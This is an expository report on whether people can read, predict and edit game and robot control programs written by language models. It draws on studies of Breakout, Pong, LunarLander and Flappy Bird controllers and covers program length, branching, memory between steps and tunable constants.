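# Readability and human editing of policy programs written by language models

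## What a policy program is and what reading one is for

A policy program is source code that controls an agent, such as a game character, a simulated vehicle or a robot, by computing an action from what the agent observes. Programmers have written such controllers by hand for decades, and game studios mostly still do. Since about 2022, researchers have also had language models write them, as an alternative to training a neural network. Apart from performance, the usual argument for doing so is that people can read code and therefore correct it.

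The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. In a simple video game with a ball and a paddle, for example, the state at each step is the positions and speeds of the ball and the paddle. The agent picks an action (left, right or stay), the state changes, and the game returns a reward, a number that scores what just happened, such as one point for every brick the ball hits. An episode is one full run of the game, which here ends when the paddle misses the ball. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions, written as a function $\pi$ from states to actions. The aim is to find the $\pi$ with the largest expected total reward over an episode, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} R(s_t, \pi(s_t))\right]$, where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $R$ is the reward function. Some environments supply an object-based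 state, which is a list of named objects with their positions and speeds. Others supply only the pixels on the screen, so software has to find the ball before any rule about the ball can apply.

A neural policy keeps its rule for choosing actions in the weights of a trained network. The network takes an observation as a list of numbers and computes an action by multiplying and adding through several layers. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained to drive a simulated racing car, with three layers of 600 nodes each and some smaller ones. Nobody can point to the weight that means "brake before the bend", and changing what the network does usually requires more training. A policy program holds the rule as statements, which people can edit to change what it does. A language model may have written the program, but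 the program plays without one. *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) uses its title phrase for the ability to produce such programs.

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, point out that a neural network is itself a program, in a small language whose only operations add layers and nodes. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, compared different types of policy by rewriting all of them, networks included, as plain Python with one arithmetic step after another. For all but small networks, the result is code that nobody would want to read, so being code isn't enough to make a policy readable.

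### Where readable policies come from

Language models write policy programs in a loop. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) ran a simple version in *When are LLM’s sufficient policy optimizers for sequential RL tasks?* They gave Gemini 3 Pro the states, actions and reward function of an environment as Python code, but withheld the rules by which states change. The model wrote ten candidate policies, along with extra measurements to take during play. After all ten had played, the model received the best one with its results, wrote a reflection on its performance, and then wrote a new batch. The resulting policies matched or beat the best conventional algorithm tested in 15 of 19 environments, though most of these environments are public, so the model's training data probably included descriptions of them. The policies did worse than the conventional algorithms on simulated robots that need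 exact joint torques.

Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files, run programs and read the output, go through the same loop with less supervision. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) had the coding agent Codex write a controller for the Atari game Breakout. The score rose from 387 to 507, then 839, then the maximum of 864, as the agent reviewed recordings of play and fixed one failure after another.

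A search procedure can also write policy programs, if someone first designs a domain-specific language, a small programming language for one kind of task. Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, built one for 14 games with continuous movement. Its main sensor is the raycast, which measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in a given direction. An enumerator generates well-formed expressions up to a size limit, short ones first, and tries them in the game. Dozens of bans shrink the search. For example, the enumerator skips "if not b then A else B" because "if b then B else A" does the same thing. In their strongest method, a coding agent writes the outline of a policy with gaps in it, and the enumerator fills them.

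Distillation fits a simpler model, often a decision tree, to imitate a neural policy that already plays well. In Kohler and colleagues' procedure, the network plays, and a fitting algorithm builds a tree from the recorded states and actions. When the tree then plays, its mistakes lead it to states the network never visited. The procedure looks up what the network would have done in those states, adds the answers to the data and fits the tree again. In their tests, this repeated correction worked better than copying the network once. The finished tree consists of yes-or-no threshold tests and can be printed directly as nested if-statements.

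This report is about programs written by language models, but few studies have tested how people cope with them, so it often relies on experiments with distilled trees and programs in domain-specific languages. Such studies are scarce partly because researchers were testing people on decision trees well before language models could write a working controller. User studies also take a lot of effort. Kohler and colleagues list the time, the variety of participants and the ethics approval they require, and it would be hard to repeat all this for each new way of generating code.

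How useful the substitutes are depends on what they measured. A nested if-statement is much the same whoever wrote it, so a finding about how people follow branches probably applies to programs written by language models too. Findings are less likely to apply where names and comments matter, because a distilled tree has no comments and its only names are those of its inputs, whereas a language model names every variable and adds comments that may be false. Length is also a problem, since an enumerator that tries short expressions first tends to return short programs, while a coding agent need not write short ones.

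### Describing, predicting, changing

Suppose a paddle game hands its controller three numbers, and the controller looks like this (the example is invented):

```
def policy(ball_x, ball_vx, paddle_x):
    target = ball_x + 4 * ball_vx
    if target > paddle_x + 2: return "right"
    if target < paddle_x - 2: return "left"
    return "stay"
```

A reader may want to describe the strategy, which is easy for this program. It moves the paddle toward where the ball will be in four steps, unless the paddle is already about there.

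Understanding a program's strategy may not be enough to predict its next action. Suppose the ball is at 50 and moves left at 3 units per step, and the paddle is at 40. The target is 50 − 12 = 38, which is to the left of the paddle. But the program moves the paddle left only if the target is below 40 − 2 = 38. The target is exactly 38, so the paddle stays. A reader who relied on the strategy alone could easily answer "left".

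This second ability is called simulatability, a term from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton noted that this could refer to the size of the whole model or to the work needed to produce a single output, and that the two can differ. A full decision tree with ten levels of questions contains 1,023 in total, but any one decision passes through only ten. Lipton also concluded that no type of model is inherently interpretable, and that a long enough rule list or a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. What counts as "reasonable" time is subjective, though human patience narrows the range.

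Lipton wrote about models that classify or forecast, and set reinforcement learning aside. Kohler and colleagues applied the idea to policies and measured both senses by proxy. They used the running time of one decision to stand for the work of following it, and the file size in bytes to stand for the size of the whole policy. These measurements of code are easy to compute and make it possible to compare thousands of policies, but nobody reads the programs to produce them.

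Unlike a one-off classifier, many policy programs keep a memory from step to step, which makes their actions harder to predict. Weng's Breakout controller counts the steps since it last scored and shifts its aim when the count gets high, so the same screen image can lead to different actions. To predict the next action, a reader needs the current contents of the memory as well as the code. In randomly generated grid mazes, some of Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill's programs estimated from experience how each kind of cell behaves, then reran a standard planning method, such as Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, at every step. A programmer could easily recognize and describe this strategy, but predicting its actions by hand would be impractical because of the calculation involved.

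The remaining job is to change the behavior as intended. If the paddle keeps arriving late for fast balls, someone might edit the 4 to an 8 so that the program projects the ball's path further ahead. The field has walls at 0 and 100. A ball at 90 moving right at 3 units per step now gives a target of 114, so the paddle moves to the right wall and stays there, while the real ball bounces and comes back to 86. With the old value, the same oversight caused an error of only 4 units (a target of 102, a ball at 98) and probably did no harm. The person making the edit may have described the strategy and predicted every action correctly, but the error depends on the walls, which are not in the code.

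Real cases look similar. Weng's controller returned the ball reliably but got stuck at 387 points because the ball's path repeated forever and hit no new bricks. The coding agent found this from a video and a log of the last few dozen steps. A person can also improve a controller without understanding it, by trying 5, 6 and 7 in place of the 4 and keeping whichever scores best. Evidence that people can do one of these things is therefore weak evidence that they can do another, and a study's report of "interpretability" is of little use unless readers know which of them the participants did.

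### The claim, and how often anyone tests it

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) claim in *Code Evolution for Control* that policies in the form of code "can be directly inspected, modified, and formally verified". Their example is a 59-line program that lands a simulated spacecraft. They measured interpretability by the number of lines and the cyclomatic complexity (roughly, the number of decision points plus one). They ran no tests with readers and gave no formal proof.

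The claim that people can read policy programs is older than language models that could write them. Verma and colleagues made a version of it in 2018 about programs found by a search procedure, which looked for a program close to their neural driver. The throttle policy they print has three lines, with a test of whether the car is near the middle of the track and two almost identical formulas. They call their policies "human-readable by construction" and say that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments". Still, reading the program helped them test it against faulty equipment. It used only two of the car's 29 sensors, so they knew which two to block.

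They also did some formal verification, which means proving that a property holds for all inputs in a given range instead of testing a sample. They proved, for example, that if the engine-speed readings have barely changed over the last few steps, the throttle command cannot jump by more than 0.49. So the "verified" part of the claim had support from the start, at least for tiny programs. This part also depends least on human readers because a solver checks the property, though someone still has to decide which property is worth proving.

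In *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), language models took over writing the programs. The robots received commands in English, and a model turned each command into a few lines of Python, such as a loop that moves the robot sideways until its camera detects an apple. Liang, Huang and colleagues write that the policies are interpretable because they are code, "allowing for easy modification and reuse". The experiments in the main text measure how often the generated code works.

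By 2026 policy programs had grown well beyond these examples, but they were still described in the vocabulary of 2018. Huang and Xiao report that coding agents, starting from an empty file, wrote controllers that beat the strongest built-in opponent of StarCraft II and win whole games of Civilization by conquest. In *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (Gallego, 2026), coding agents developed a C program that reaches the last floor of a long survival game in about half of 2,048 unseen worlds. Gallego describes running such programs as "auditable", but also calls the finished policy "monolithic", with general skills and the strategy for one goal mixed together.

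Sometimes the intended reader is software rather than a person. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of code in agent systems, lists "inspectable" among the basic properties of code and defines it as leaving traces that the surrounding software can read, store and act upon. That may well be true and useful, but the definition does not cover whether people can read the code.

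Bashir and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had systematically evaluated the interpretability of programmatic policies, and that the common method was to print a program and declare it interpretable. (A study with 93 participants is an exception.) Human evaluation is also rare in explainable AI as a whole. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 128, or 0.7%, included a study with people. That figure is probably too low, since they searched only titles and abstracts, which don't always mention such a study, but they reply that even a tenfold undercount would bring the share to just 7%. They also cite an earlier survey, much smaller but closer to the subject, in which 8 of 25 papers on explainable reinforcement learning had some user testing. Some of the papers they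 read mentioned human evaluation but did none, and one reason given was that the method was explainable by design and needed no test.

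## How long and how branched the programs are

Authors report program length more often than anything else that bears on readability. The shortest program described below has 59 lines, about a page. Gallego's program for the survival game Craftax is much larger, with 149 rules and 152 helper functions.

Several of the counts come from *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (Kuang, Rong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote outlines of Python programs for three Atari games and had a language model revise each one up to 20 times. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026), Qiu, Xu and colleagues gave their model only screenshots of a game and let it try up to eight versions of a program. They print the central parts of a program that plays 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles together.

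| Source | Task | Model | Lines | Tests (if, elif, loops) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | LunarLander | GPT-4o | 59 | 13 in a shortened excerpt | mean reward 143.6 |
| Kuang and colleagues | Pong | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 131 | 16 | 21 (the maximum) |
| Kuang and colleagues | Breakout | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 125 | 24 | 353 of 864 |
| Kuang and colleagues | Space Invaders | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 146 | 28 | 1,200 |
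| Qiu and colleagues | 2048 | Qwen3.8-27B | 153 | 13 in the two main functions | 3,192 (target 1,024) |
| *Learning Beyond Gradients* | Breakout | GPT-5.4 | not given | not given | 864 of 864 |

The line counts don't all cover the same kind of work. In the 2048 program, the rule that chooses a move takes 21 of the 153 lines. Much of the rest turns a screenshot into a board. The program samples a small patch of color in each of the 16 cells, looks the color up in a stored palette, and checks the result against what its last move should have produced. The Atari programs of Kuang and colleagues receive the positions and speeds of all objects, so they need no such code. But their line counts include docstrings, blocks of explanatory text that Python ignores when it runs the program. Docstrings make up most of the 49 lines in the first version of their Pong program.

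A policy may also come with other files. For a batch of Atari runs, Weng required each coding agent to leave five files: the policy, a log of every trial, a summary table, a chart and a description. Someone who wants to know why a rule exists may have to look in the log.

### The 59-line lander

In LunarLander, a program steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad by firing one of three engines or none. It receives eight numbers giving the craft's position, speed, tilt and spin, and whether each leg touches the ground. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o maintain a population of ten programs and write new ones based on the better performers. They tried three ways of prompting it, with about 45 model calls per run. Two gave the model little information about what had gone wrong in flight, and their programs ended with average rewards of 9.1 and 6.2. The third added flight statistics, descriptions of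 failures and hints about the task, and its programs averaged 66.6. A longer run with the third method, using about 200 calls, produced the 59-line program.

The comparison was a neural policy with about 10,000 parameters, trained for a million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The program succeeded in 70% of episodes and the network in 60%, where success means a total reward of at least 200. But the network had the higher mean reward, 214 against 143.6. The program must have done badly in its failed episodes, averaging 12 at most, because its successful episodes alone contribute at least 140 to the mean.

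The program's lead in success rate is also uncertain. Guo and colleagues scored each program on ten episodes during the search. If the final percentages also come from ten episodes, as they probably do given that they are round numbers, the difference between 70% and 60% is one landing.

The paper names two measures of interpretability, lines of code and cyclomatic complexity, but its results table includes only lines of code. The line counts are also inconsistent. In the table, programs from the shorter runs have 30 to 50 lines. According to the discussion, the longer run cut the code from 80 lines to 59, which the paper takes as a sign that the model was learning to write more elegant programs. Compared with the table's figures, 59 lines is an increase. The paper also reports no reader tests, so the only evidence that the program is easy to understand is its length and the printed excerpt.

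### Counting the branches

McCabe introduced cyclomatic complexity in 1976 as a measure of how much a program branches. Draw the program as a flow chart with $N$ boxes and $E$ arrows between them, with one entrance and one exit. The complexity is

$$M = E - N + 2.$$

The invented paddle controller above has two tests, three return statements and an exit, which makes six boxes. Seven arrows connect them, so its complexity is 7 − 6 + 2 = 3. For ordinary code, complexity equals the number of tests plus one.

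The printed excerpt of the lander program has 13 tests, counted by hand, which gives it a complexity of 14. Two tests of altitude divide the flight into high, middle and low. At high altitude the program makes up to three more tests, for falling too fast and for tilting or spinning to either side. At middle altitude there are five, for falling speed, sideways drift and tilt. Near the ground there are three, for falling speed and for being too far to either side of the pad. Four of the 13 tests join two comparisons with "and" or "or", and some tools count each comparison separately, which gives a complexity of 18. The excerpt also contains 17 numeric thresholds. It leaves out some special cases in the full program, such as those for leg contact, so the complexity of all 59 lines is probably higher.

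Studies count complexity differently enough to affect comparisons between them. Kuang and colleagues report complexities of 2 and 16 for their first and best Pong programs, which equal the number of tests in the printed code, without adding one. The lander excerpt scores 13 when counted the same way.

Programs with similar numbers can also take very different amounts of work to read. In the lander excerpt, every test that succeeds immediately returns an action, so the code has only 14 routes, none with more than seven tests. A reader who wants to know what happens at middle altitude can ignore the rest of the code.

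The Pong program's function for moving the paddle has only seven tests, but several of them adjust the same number in turn. This number is the tolerance, the distance from its target within which the paddle stays still. Suppose the ball is 110 pixels away and moves vertically at 1 pixel per step. The basic formula gives a tolerance of about 6.8. Because the ball is far away and slow, a test halves it to 3.4. If the paddle is also near the top of the screen, another test multiplies it by 0.7, which leaves 2.4. The program compares the paddle's distance from its target with the tolerance only after these adjustments.

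Each adjustment may or may not apply, so the possible routes multiply. The first adjustment has two outcomes, a pair of nested tests about balls moving straight up or down has three, the screen edge test has two and the final choice of action has three. Multiplying these gives 36 routes, and missing data adds one more. The seven tests therefore produce 37 routes, compared with 14 from the lander's 13 tests. The formula for the tolerance also has three upper or lower limits, written with "min" and "max". Cyclomatic complexity excludes these, although a reader has to check whether each limit applies.

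Some programs barely branch but are still hard to follow. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints, Weng had a coding agent build a walking controller out of sine waves, with one rhythm per leg. The first version averaged about 2,290 points, and heading corrections and further tuning raised this to about 3,160. The agent then added a planner to this controller. At every step, the planner makes dozens of small random changes to the upcoming movements, simulates each variant a few steps ahead, and carries out the first movement of the best one. The final controller averaged about 6,000 points. The published sketch of the planner has a complexity of only 3, with one loop and one if-statement, but no one could work out its next action on paper.

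An unattended run on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of ladders, keys and traps, produced a program that scored 400 points by following a fixed route of 86 macro-actions (short prepared sequences of moves), almost without regard to what is on the screen. A reader can tell exactly what the program will do next, but it is hard to change because each move depends on the timing of the ones before, and an early delay could spoil everything that follows.

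### How the Breakout controller grew

Few papers include the intermediate versions of a program. *Learning Beyond Gradients* is an exception, and it describes the Breakout controller in enough detail for readers to follow how the program gained its branches.

The coding agent, Codex, first compared screenshots with the game console's 128 bytes of memory to find which bytes hold the positions of the ball and the paddle. Its first controller predicted where the ball would come down and scored 99. A version without one of the original aiming offsets reached 387, but then the ball got stuck in a repeating path that hit no new bricks.

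To break the loop, Codex added a rule that counts the steps since the last point. After 1,024 steps without one, the controller aims 12 pixels to one side of the predicted landing point, then 12 to the other side, then 6 to each side, switching every 256 steps. The rule added four tests and three settings: how long to wait, how often to switch and how far from the predicted landing point to aim. The score rose to 507.

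Then the controller began to miss fast balls low on the screen. It was aiming six steps ahead of them, so the paddle overshot. Codex added a branch that aimed only three steps ahead for these balls. The branch needed one more test and two settings (the speed that counts as fast and the shorter lead), and it raised the score by 332 points.

The last 25 points, from 839 to 864, were harder to get. Codex tried changes to the serve, the offsets and the lookahead, many of which did nothing. Two corrections helped, and both apply only from 432 points on, when the first wall of bricks is gone. The first gradually removes the sideways offset once the ball is within eight steps of the paddle, because the offset was pulling the paddle away with only a few bricks left. The second allows for a one-step delay between a command and the paddle's movement by assuming the paddle is already 2 pixels further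 along. Together they added three tests to the program. The command for the final version also sets five values that the previous command had left unset or switched off, two of them for a rule about how the remaining bricks are distributed.

A single published file reproduces the scores of all four controllers. To get the 387-point version, the user sets several thresholds to a billion so that the newer rules never apply. All four controllers therefore have the same number of lines and the same cyclomatic complexity, although the best scores more than twice as much as the worst. Someone reading the file without its settings couldn't tell which rules are in use.

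The history also shows why a reader can't consider each rule separately. The correction that removes the offset near the paddle was needed only because the loop breaker had introduced the offset. Anyone who changes the 12 pixels would also need to check whether eight steps is still enough time to move back. The line count and the number of branches don't show this connection.

Weng calls the underlying problem "coupling complexity" and defines it as the number of interdependent states, rules, tests, feedback signals and past constraints that whoever makes a change has to consider at once. On this view, a 500-line policy can be easy to maintain if it has separate modules, good tests and clear logs, while an 80-line policy in which every line affects every other may be a "time bomb". Separate modules reduce the number of other parts a change affects, and with tests, whoever makes the change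 doesn't have to think through every consequence in advance.

The argument is plausible, and the Breakout history fits it. But Weng gives no way to calculate coupling complexity and presents its consequences as working hypotheses. The 500-line and 80-line policies are hypothetical. Weng considers what a coding agent can maintain, and an agent can easily reread a whole program before every edit. A person who returns to the code after a month may reach their limit at a much lower complexity.

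Weng's remedy is to simplify regularly. In the Atari batch, which covered 57 games with six runs each, the agents worked without human help. They had instructions to simplify the code after every new best score and to keep the simpler version only if the score held up. On a scale where 1 is the human baseline, agents that worked from images had a median score of 0.81 after about 9.7 million game steps. Two standard implementations of PPO had 0.88 and 0.92 at 10 million steps, so the rule is at least compatible with decent play. Weng doesn't report code sizes before and after simplification, so it is unknown how much code the rule removed.

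In Breakout, Codex simplified the controller more or less by accident, by turning a special case for the late game into a general rule. Codex had converted the finished controller to work from images instead of console memory, and the new version scored 310 and then 428. It reached 864 after Codex lowered the 432-point threshold so that the controller removed the offset throughout the game.

### Memory between steps

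Many of the programs here, like the Breakout controller, keep a memory from step to step. Qiu and colleagues write such a policy as

$$(a_t, m_{t+1}) = \pi(o_t, m_t),$$

where $o_t$ is what the program observes at step $t$, $a_t$ is its action and $m_t$ is whatever it has stored. The stored $m_t$ depends on the previous step, and so on back to the start of the episode.

Their 2048 program has a mild form of this problem. If moving up and moving left are both possible and would merge the same number of tiles, the program picks whichever it didn't use last time, so the same board can lead to either move. It also uses its stored board and last move to fill in cells it can't read from the screenshot, so an error in one step may carry over into the next.

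The effect is larger in Breakout. The loop breaker has five possible states (no offset, or one of four offsets), so one arrangement of ball, paddle and bricks can have five different target points. Late in the game, when the ball is low, the controller also adjusts the paddle's assumed position according to whether the last command was left, right or neither. The same picture can therefore occur with up to 15 combinations of loop-breaker state and last command. The stored information is a few numbers and takes only a few lines of code.

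Such rules are also easy to miss in testing. The loop breaker acts only after 1,024 steps without a point, so someone who edits it and watches a minute of normal play may never see the edited code run.

Robot programs often store which stage of the task the robot has reached. In *HuGo*, Choi, Ye and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write programs that send a humanoid robot commands for where to walk, where to put its hands and how high to hold its body. A separate, fixed neural network turns these commands into joint movements. A program for pressing a button may store whether the robot is approaching, lining up or pressing. This can make the code easier to read, since each stage has a name and covers a small part of the task. It also allows a new kind of mistake, where the commands within each stage are correct but the program changes stage too early or never does. A reader therefore has to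 check the conditions for changing stage as well as the commands.

Choi and colleagues' programs may also store the previous command to smooth the robot's movements. Each new command then depends partly on the one before it. With one of the two underlying networks in their tests, the program runs 50 times a second, so ten seconds of movement can involve a chain of 500 commands.

### Growth over repeated revision

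Kuang and colleagues found that their three programs all grew as Claude 3.5 Sonnet revised them. The Pong program began with 49 lines and 2 tests, and moved the paddle up or down at random. It had 94 lines and 9 tests after six revisions, and the best version, after eleven revisions, had 131 lines and 16 tests. The docstrings stayed the same, so the 82 extra lines are code and comments. The Space Invaders program started from a fuller outline and grew less, from 117 lines and 20 tests to 146 lines and 28 tests.

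The Breakout program grew from 95 lines and 5 tests to 134 lines and 24 tests by the eleventh revision. The best version, at the twentieth revision, had 125 lines and still 24 tests. Kuang and colleagues take this leveling off as a sign that the model reorganizes its code in later revisions instead of adding to it indefinitely. The evidence for this is very limited, because it consists of nine lines removed from one program. Pong was still growing when it reached its best version. In Space Invaders, the middle and best versions are the same size, but they are only one revision apart, so this is almost no evidence of leveling off.

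The setup probably also limited how much the programs grew. The researchers chose each program's functions in advance, such as one to predict the ball's path and another to choose the action, and the model could only fill these in. A coding agent with its own folder can add functions and files. The experiment also used a model from 2024, and programs may grow more or less when newer models revise them.

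Small changes don't always make a program longer or more branched. Choi and colleagues have the model make local edits and keep an edit only if it raises the success rate. One of their button-pressing programs succeeded in 90% of simulated trials but only 20% on the real robot, whose hand kept stopping a few centimeters short. The model added a margin that pushed the target further in. A later edit mostly adjusted what was already there, enlarging the margin and holding the press for longer. These corrections raised the success rate on the real robot to 90%.

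Choi and colleagues found that local edits seldom change a program's basic approach. For pushing a box to a target, some programs drove the box along a straight line through robot, box and target. Others lined the robot up with one side of the box and changed sides whenever the box drifted, which rarely finished in time. Their procedure therefore abandons a program after three failed edits in a row. They generate several programs from scratch and keep the best. A single program succeeded 43.9% of the time on average, and the best of ten succeeded 79.1% of the time.

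Qiu and colleagues describe the same problem in Snake, where the task was to eat six apples without crashing. One developer (a copy of the language model) estimated the snake's speed from pixels and kept adding safety margins and other refinements. Its first four versions ate 0, 0, 2 and 1 apples. The developer was then allowed to inspect another copy's program, which divided the screen into a grid and searched for a path. It switched to the same approach, and its next version ate six. A later addition reduced the score to four, so the developer removed it and the score returned to six.

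Deleting code was part of the fix for a program that played NS-Shaft, a game about dropping from platform to platform. The program kept waiting for its character to fall while the character was standing on solid ground. After another copy of the model pointed this out, the developer removed two waiting rules and added one for walking off the edge. Survival time rose from 6.8 to 12.0 seconds. It fell to 2.5 seconds with the next revision, then rose to 18.3 with the one after that, exceeding the goal of 15.

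## What the numbers in the code mean and who can change them

Policy programs contain many numbers, such as the thresholds in the LunarLander excerpt or the number of steps the Breakout controller waits before it changes its aim. Programmers call such a number a magic constant when the reason for its value isn't clear from its name or context. Changing a constant takes a few keystrokes, so constants are an obvious place to start correcting a program. But the person making the change has to know what the number does and what it should be instead.

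Some constants stand for a physical quantity, such as a distance in pixels or a number of steps to look ahead, and a person can compare them with a measurement. A threshold, such as the altitude at which a lander starts to brake, also has a unit, but its best value depends on how the rest of the system behaves, so someone usually has to find it by trial and error. Fitted weights are even harder to interpret, because a search procedure chose them for how well they score together, and often no individual weight can be explained further.

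### Where the numbers come from

A language model first sets the constants in its code by guessing from prior knowledge. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had a model write controllers for Atari games. They told it in the prompt that nothing would tune its constants, and that it should choose "values you can justify from the observed transitions" and later revise any that the evidence did not settle.

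A model can include the right kind of rule but guess the wrong number for it. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, had models write programs that divide the capacity of a 5G cell between a service with a guaranteed speed and ordinary traffic. Sometimes the signal fades so badly that no share of the capacity could deliver the guaranteed speed, and the program should then release most of the guaranteed service's share. When the prompt described the environment in confident terms, 13 of 20 first programs included a release rule, against 3 of 20 with hedged wording, but no wording produced a correct threshold. None of the 144 programs written without feedback beat a fixed division of the capacity. The model produced a working threshold only when it revised its best programs using their scores.

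Models may also reuse a familiar number where it doesn't fit. *Prior Knowledge or Search* (2026) reports this for programs that run on graphics processors. The model kept choosing the same settings, such as 256 threads, for inputs of different sizes, although the fastest setting often changed with the size. The slowdown can be tiny (about 1% for one small input), and these programs are not policies, so this is only weak evidence about controllers.

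The second source of the numbers is tuning against reward. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues, 2025) replaced every number in a model-written program with a placeholder and used a simple search to try 100 sets of values. This raised the reward on all five simulated tasks, from 533 to 591 for swinging up a pendulum and from 33.8 to 152.5 for making a four-legged robot walk backward. The language model was small, and a stronger one might have left less to gain from tuning. But *Magellan* (2026), which concerns rules inside compilers, also found that tuning the numbers separately worked better than having a model search for both together.

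Other constants begin as a patch for one failure. In Choi and colleagues' button-pressing program, for example, the model added a margin because the real robot's hand kept stopping short. The hand doesn't stop short in simulation, so someone who tests the program only there could easily conclude that the margin is pointless and delete it.

### Two numbers in a Pong controller

The short Pong controller in *Code to Control* receives the positions and speeds of the ball and the paddle. Its score is its points minus its opponent's when one side reaches 21. An early version moved the paddle toward the ball's current height and kept it still when it was within 8 pixels of that height. It lost 13–21, a score of −8. The record of play showed the paddle repeatedly arriving late, and the model revised the program to aim for where the ball would be in 5 steps, with a tolerance of 4 pixels. The revised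 program won the next game 21–3, a score of +18.

Both versions fit one formula. The target height is

$$y_{\text{target}} = y_{\text{ball}} + L \cdot v_{\text{ball}},$$

where $v_{\text{ball}}$ is the ball's vertical speed and $L$ is the lead in steps. The paddle moves only if it is more than $D$ pixels from the target. The early version has $L = 0$ and $D = 8$, and the revised one has $L = 5$ and $D = 4$.

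Suppose the ball is 100 pixels below the top of the screen and moving down 3 pixels per step, and the paddle is at 106. With the old numbers, the target is 100. The paddle is 6 pixels away, which is within tolerance, so it waits. With the new numbers, the target is 100 + 5 × 3 = 115. The paddle is 9 pixels away, so it starts moving down at once.

A reader can tell from the code that each extra step of lead moves the target by 3 pixels for this ball, by 1 for a slow one and not at all for a ball flying level. The reason 5 works is harder to see. When the ball arrives at the paddle, the target is still 15 pixels beyond the ball, so a paddle 16 pixels tall that sat exactly on its target would miss. The rule works because the paddle lags behind its target, so the best lead is roughly that lag in steps. The lag isn't in the code, but a person could measure it from a recording. Someone who doubled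 the lead without measuring should expect the paddle to overshoot fast balls and play slow ones much as before.

A person can also work out how large or small the tolerance can usefully be. A 16-pixel paddle reaches 8 pixels either side of its center, so with a tolerance of 8 it can stop when the ball is level with its edge. With a tolerance of 1, a paddle that moves several pixels at a time could jump back and forth across the target without ever stopping.

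How much each number contributed to the 26-point gain is unknown, because the model changed both at once and each score comes from a single game. The lead probably mattered more, since the paddle had been arriving late. Adding the lead also required a new term for the ball's speed, which the old program lacked. A person who could edit only the old program's numbers could therefore have changed only the tolerance.

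Most revisions did not go this well. Ahmed and colleagues ran six Atari games three times each, with 20 episodes per run and a revision after each episode except the last. Of the 360 episodes, 72% scored below the best so far in their run, and 28% scored more than 25% below the previous episode. Every program ran without crashing and returned valid actions, so the lower scores came from worse play. Some of the drops must be luck, because one game is a noisy test of a program. Still, the researchers had good reason to store the best version separately, since it appeared at episode 5 in the median run.

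With that safeguard, the method's best programs scored higher on all six games than a language model that chose each action directly. On three of the games, not including Pong, they also beat neural policies trained with PPO for 20 million steps.

### Refitting the constants in Flappy Bird

In Flappy Bird, gravity pulls a bird down, each flap pushes it up, and it has to pass through gaps between pipes. Ahmed and colleagues used the game to test how far a program can adapt when only its numbers change. They tried the best controllers from three runs on the ordinary game under eight changes to gravity, drag, flap strength, pipe speed and gap width. A controller survived if it lasted 20,000 steps.

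All three controllers survived four of the changes with no adjustment: stronger gravity, drag that grows with speed, a rise in gravity partway through the game, and a narrower gap. The one controller printed in the paper suggests why. It calculates the middle of the gap from the positions of the pipes and sets its safety margin at a quarter of the gap's height (but at least 20 pixels), so a narrower gap changes its behavior without anyone editing the code.

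When a controller failed under the new physics, a search refitted its constants without changing the rest of the program or calling the language model again. Of the five failed pairings of a controller with a physics change, three regained full survival. The other two improved but still fell short of 20,000 steps.

Refitting the numbers did not fix the program's play under reversed gravity. The printed program flaps when the bird is too low and otherwise waits for it to fall. If waiting makes the bird rise, the program needs the opposite comparison, and changing the threshold cannot turn "greater than" into "less than". Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the program would need new structure. Their conclusion holds only if flapping pushes the bird down in this version of the game. If a flap still pushes it up, both actions send the bird upward and no program could win.

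Which behavior is set by constants and which by structure also depends on how the program is written. If it had multiplied the bird's distance from the gap by a constant gain and flapped when the result was large enough, changing the sign of the gain would have reversed the rule.

Four of the 16 numbers in the printed controller have no effect on what it does, not counting zeros and the 2s used for halving. These four (3.0, 20, 0.5 and 1.5) occur only in three tests of how fast the bird is falling, and the controller returns "do nothing" whether or not each test succeeds. A person who adjusted one of them would see no change. A search could also change them without affecting the score, so a difference between the old and refitted values need not mean anything.

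### Named features and unexplained weights

A game controller can return "up" or "down", but a walking robot needs a precise torque for every motor at every step. For these tasks Ahmed and colleagues had the model write only a list of features, which are short formulas that each compute one quantity from the robot's state or the time. The action is

$$a = \mathrm{clip}\left(W\,\hat{\phi}(o,t),\; a_{\min},\; a_{\max}\right).$$

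Here $\hat{\phi}(o,t)$ is the list of features for observation $o$ at step $t$, rescaled to comparable sizes. $W$ is a matrix of weights with one row per motor and one column per feature, and "clip" keeps the result within the motors' limits. A random search fits $W$ by trying small changes to the weights and moving them in directions that raise the reward.

HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has six motors. The model wrote 14 features for it, including body height, pitch, forward speed and a sine wave that acts as a clock. The controller has one weight for each pair of motor and feature, or 6 × 14 = 84 weights. It ran 212 meters in 1,000 steps and scored 3,959, while a published planner that had access to the true simulator scored 893.

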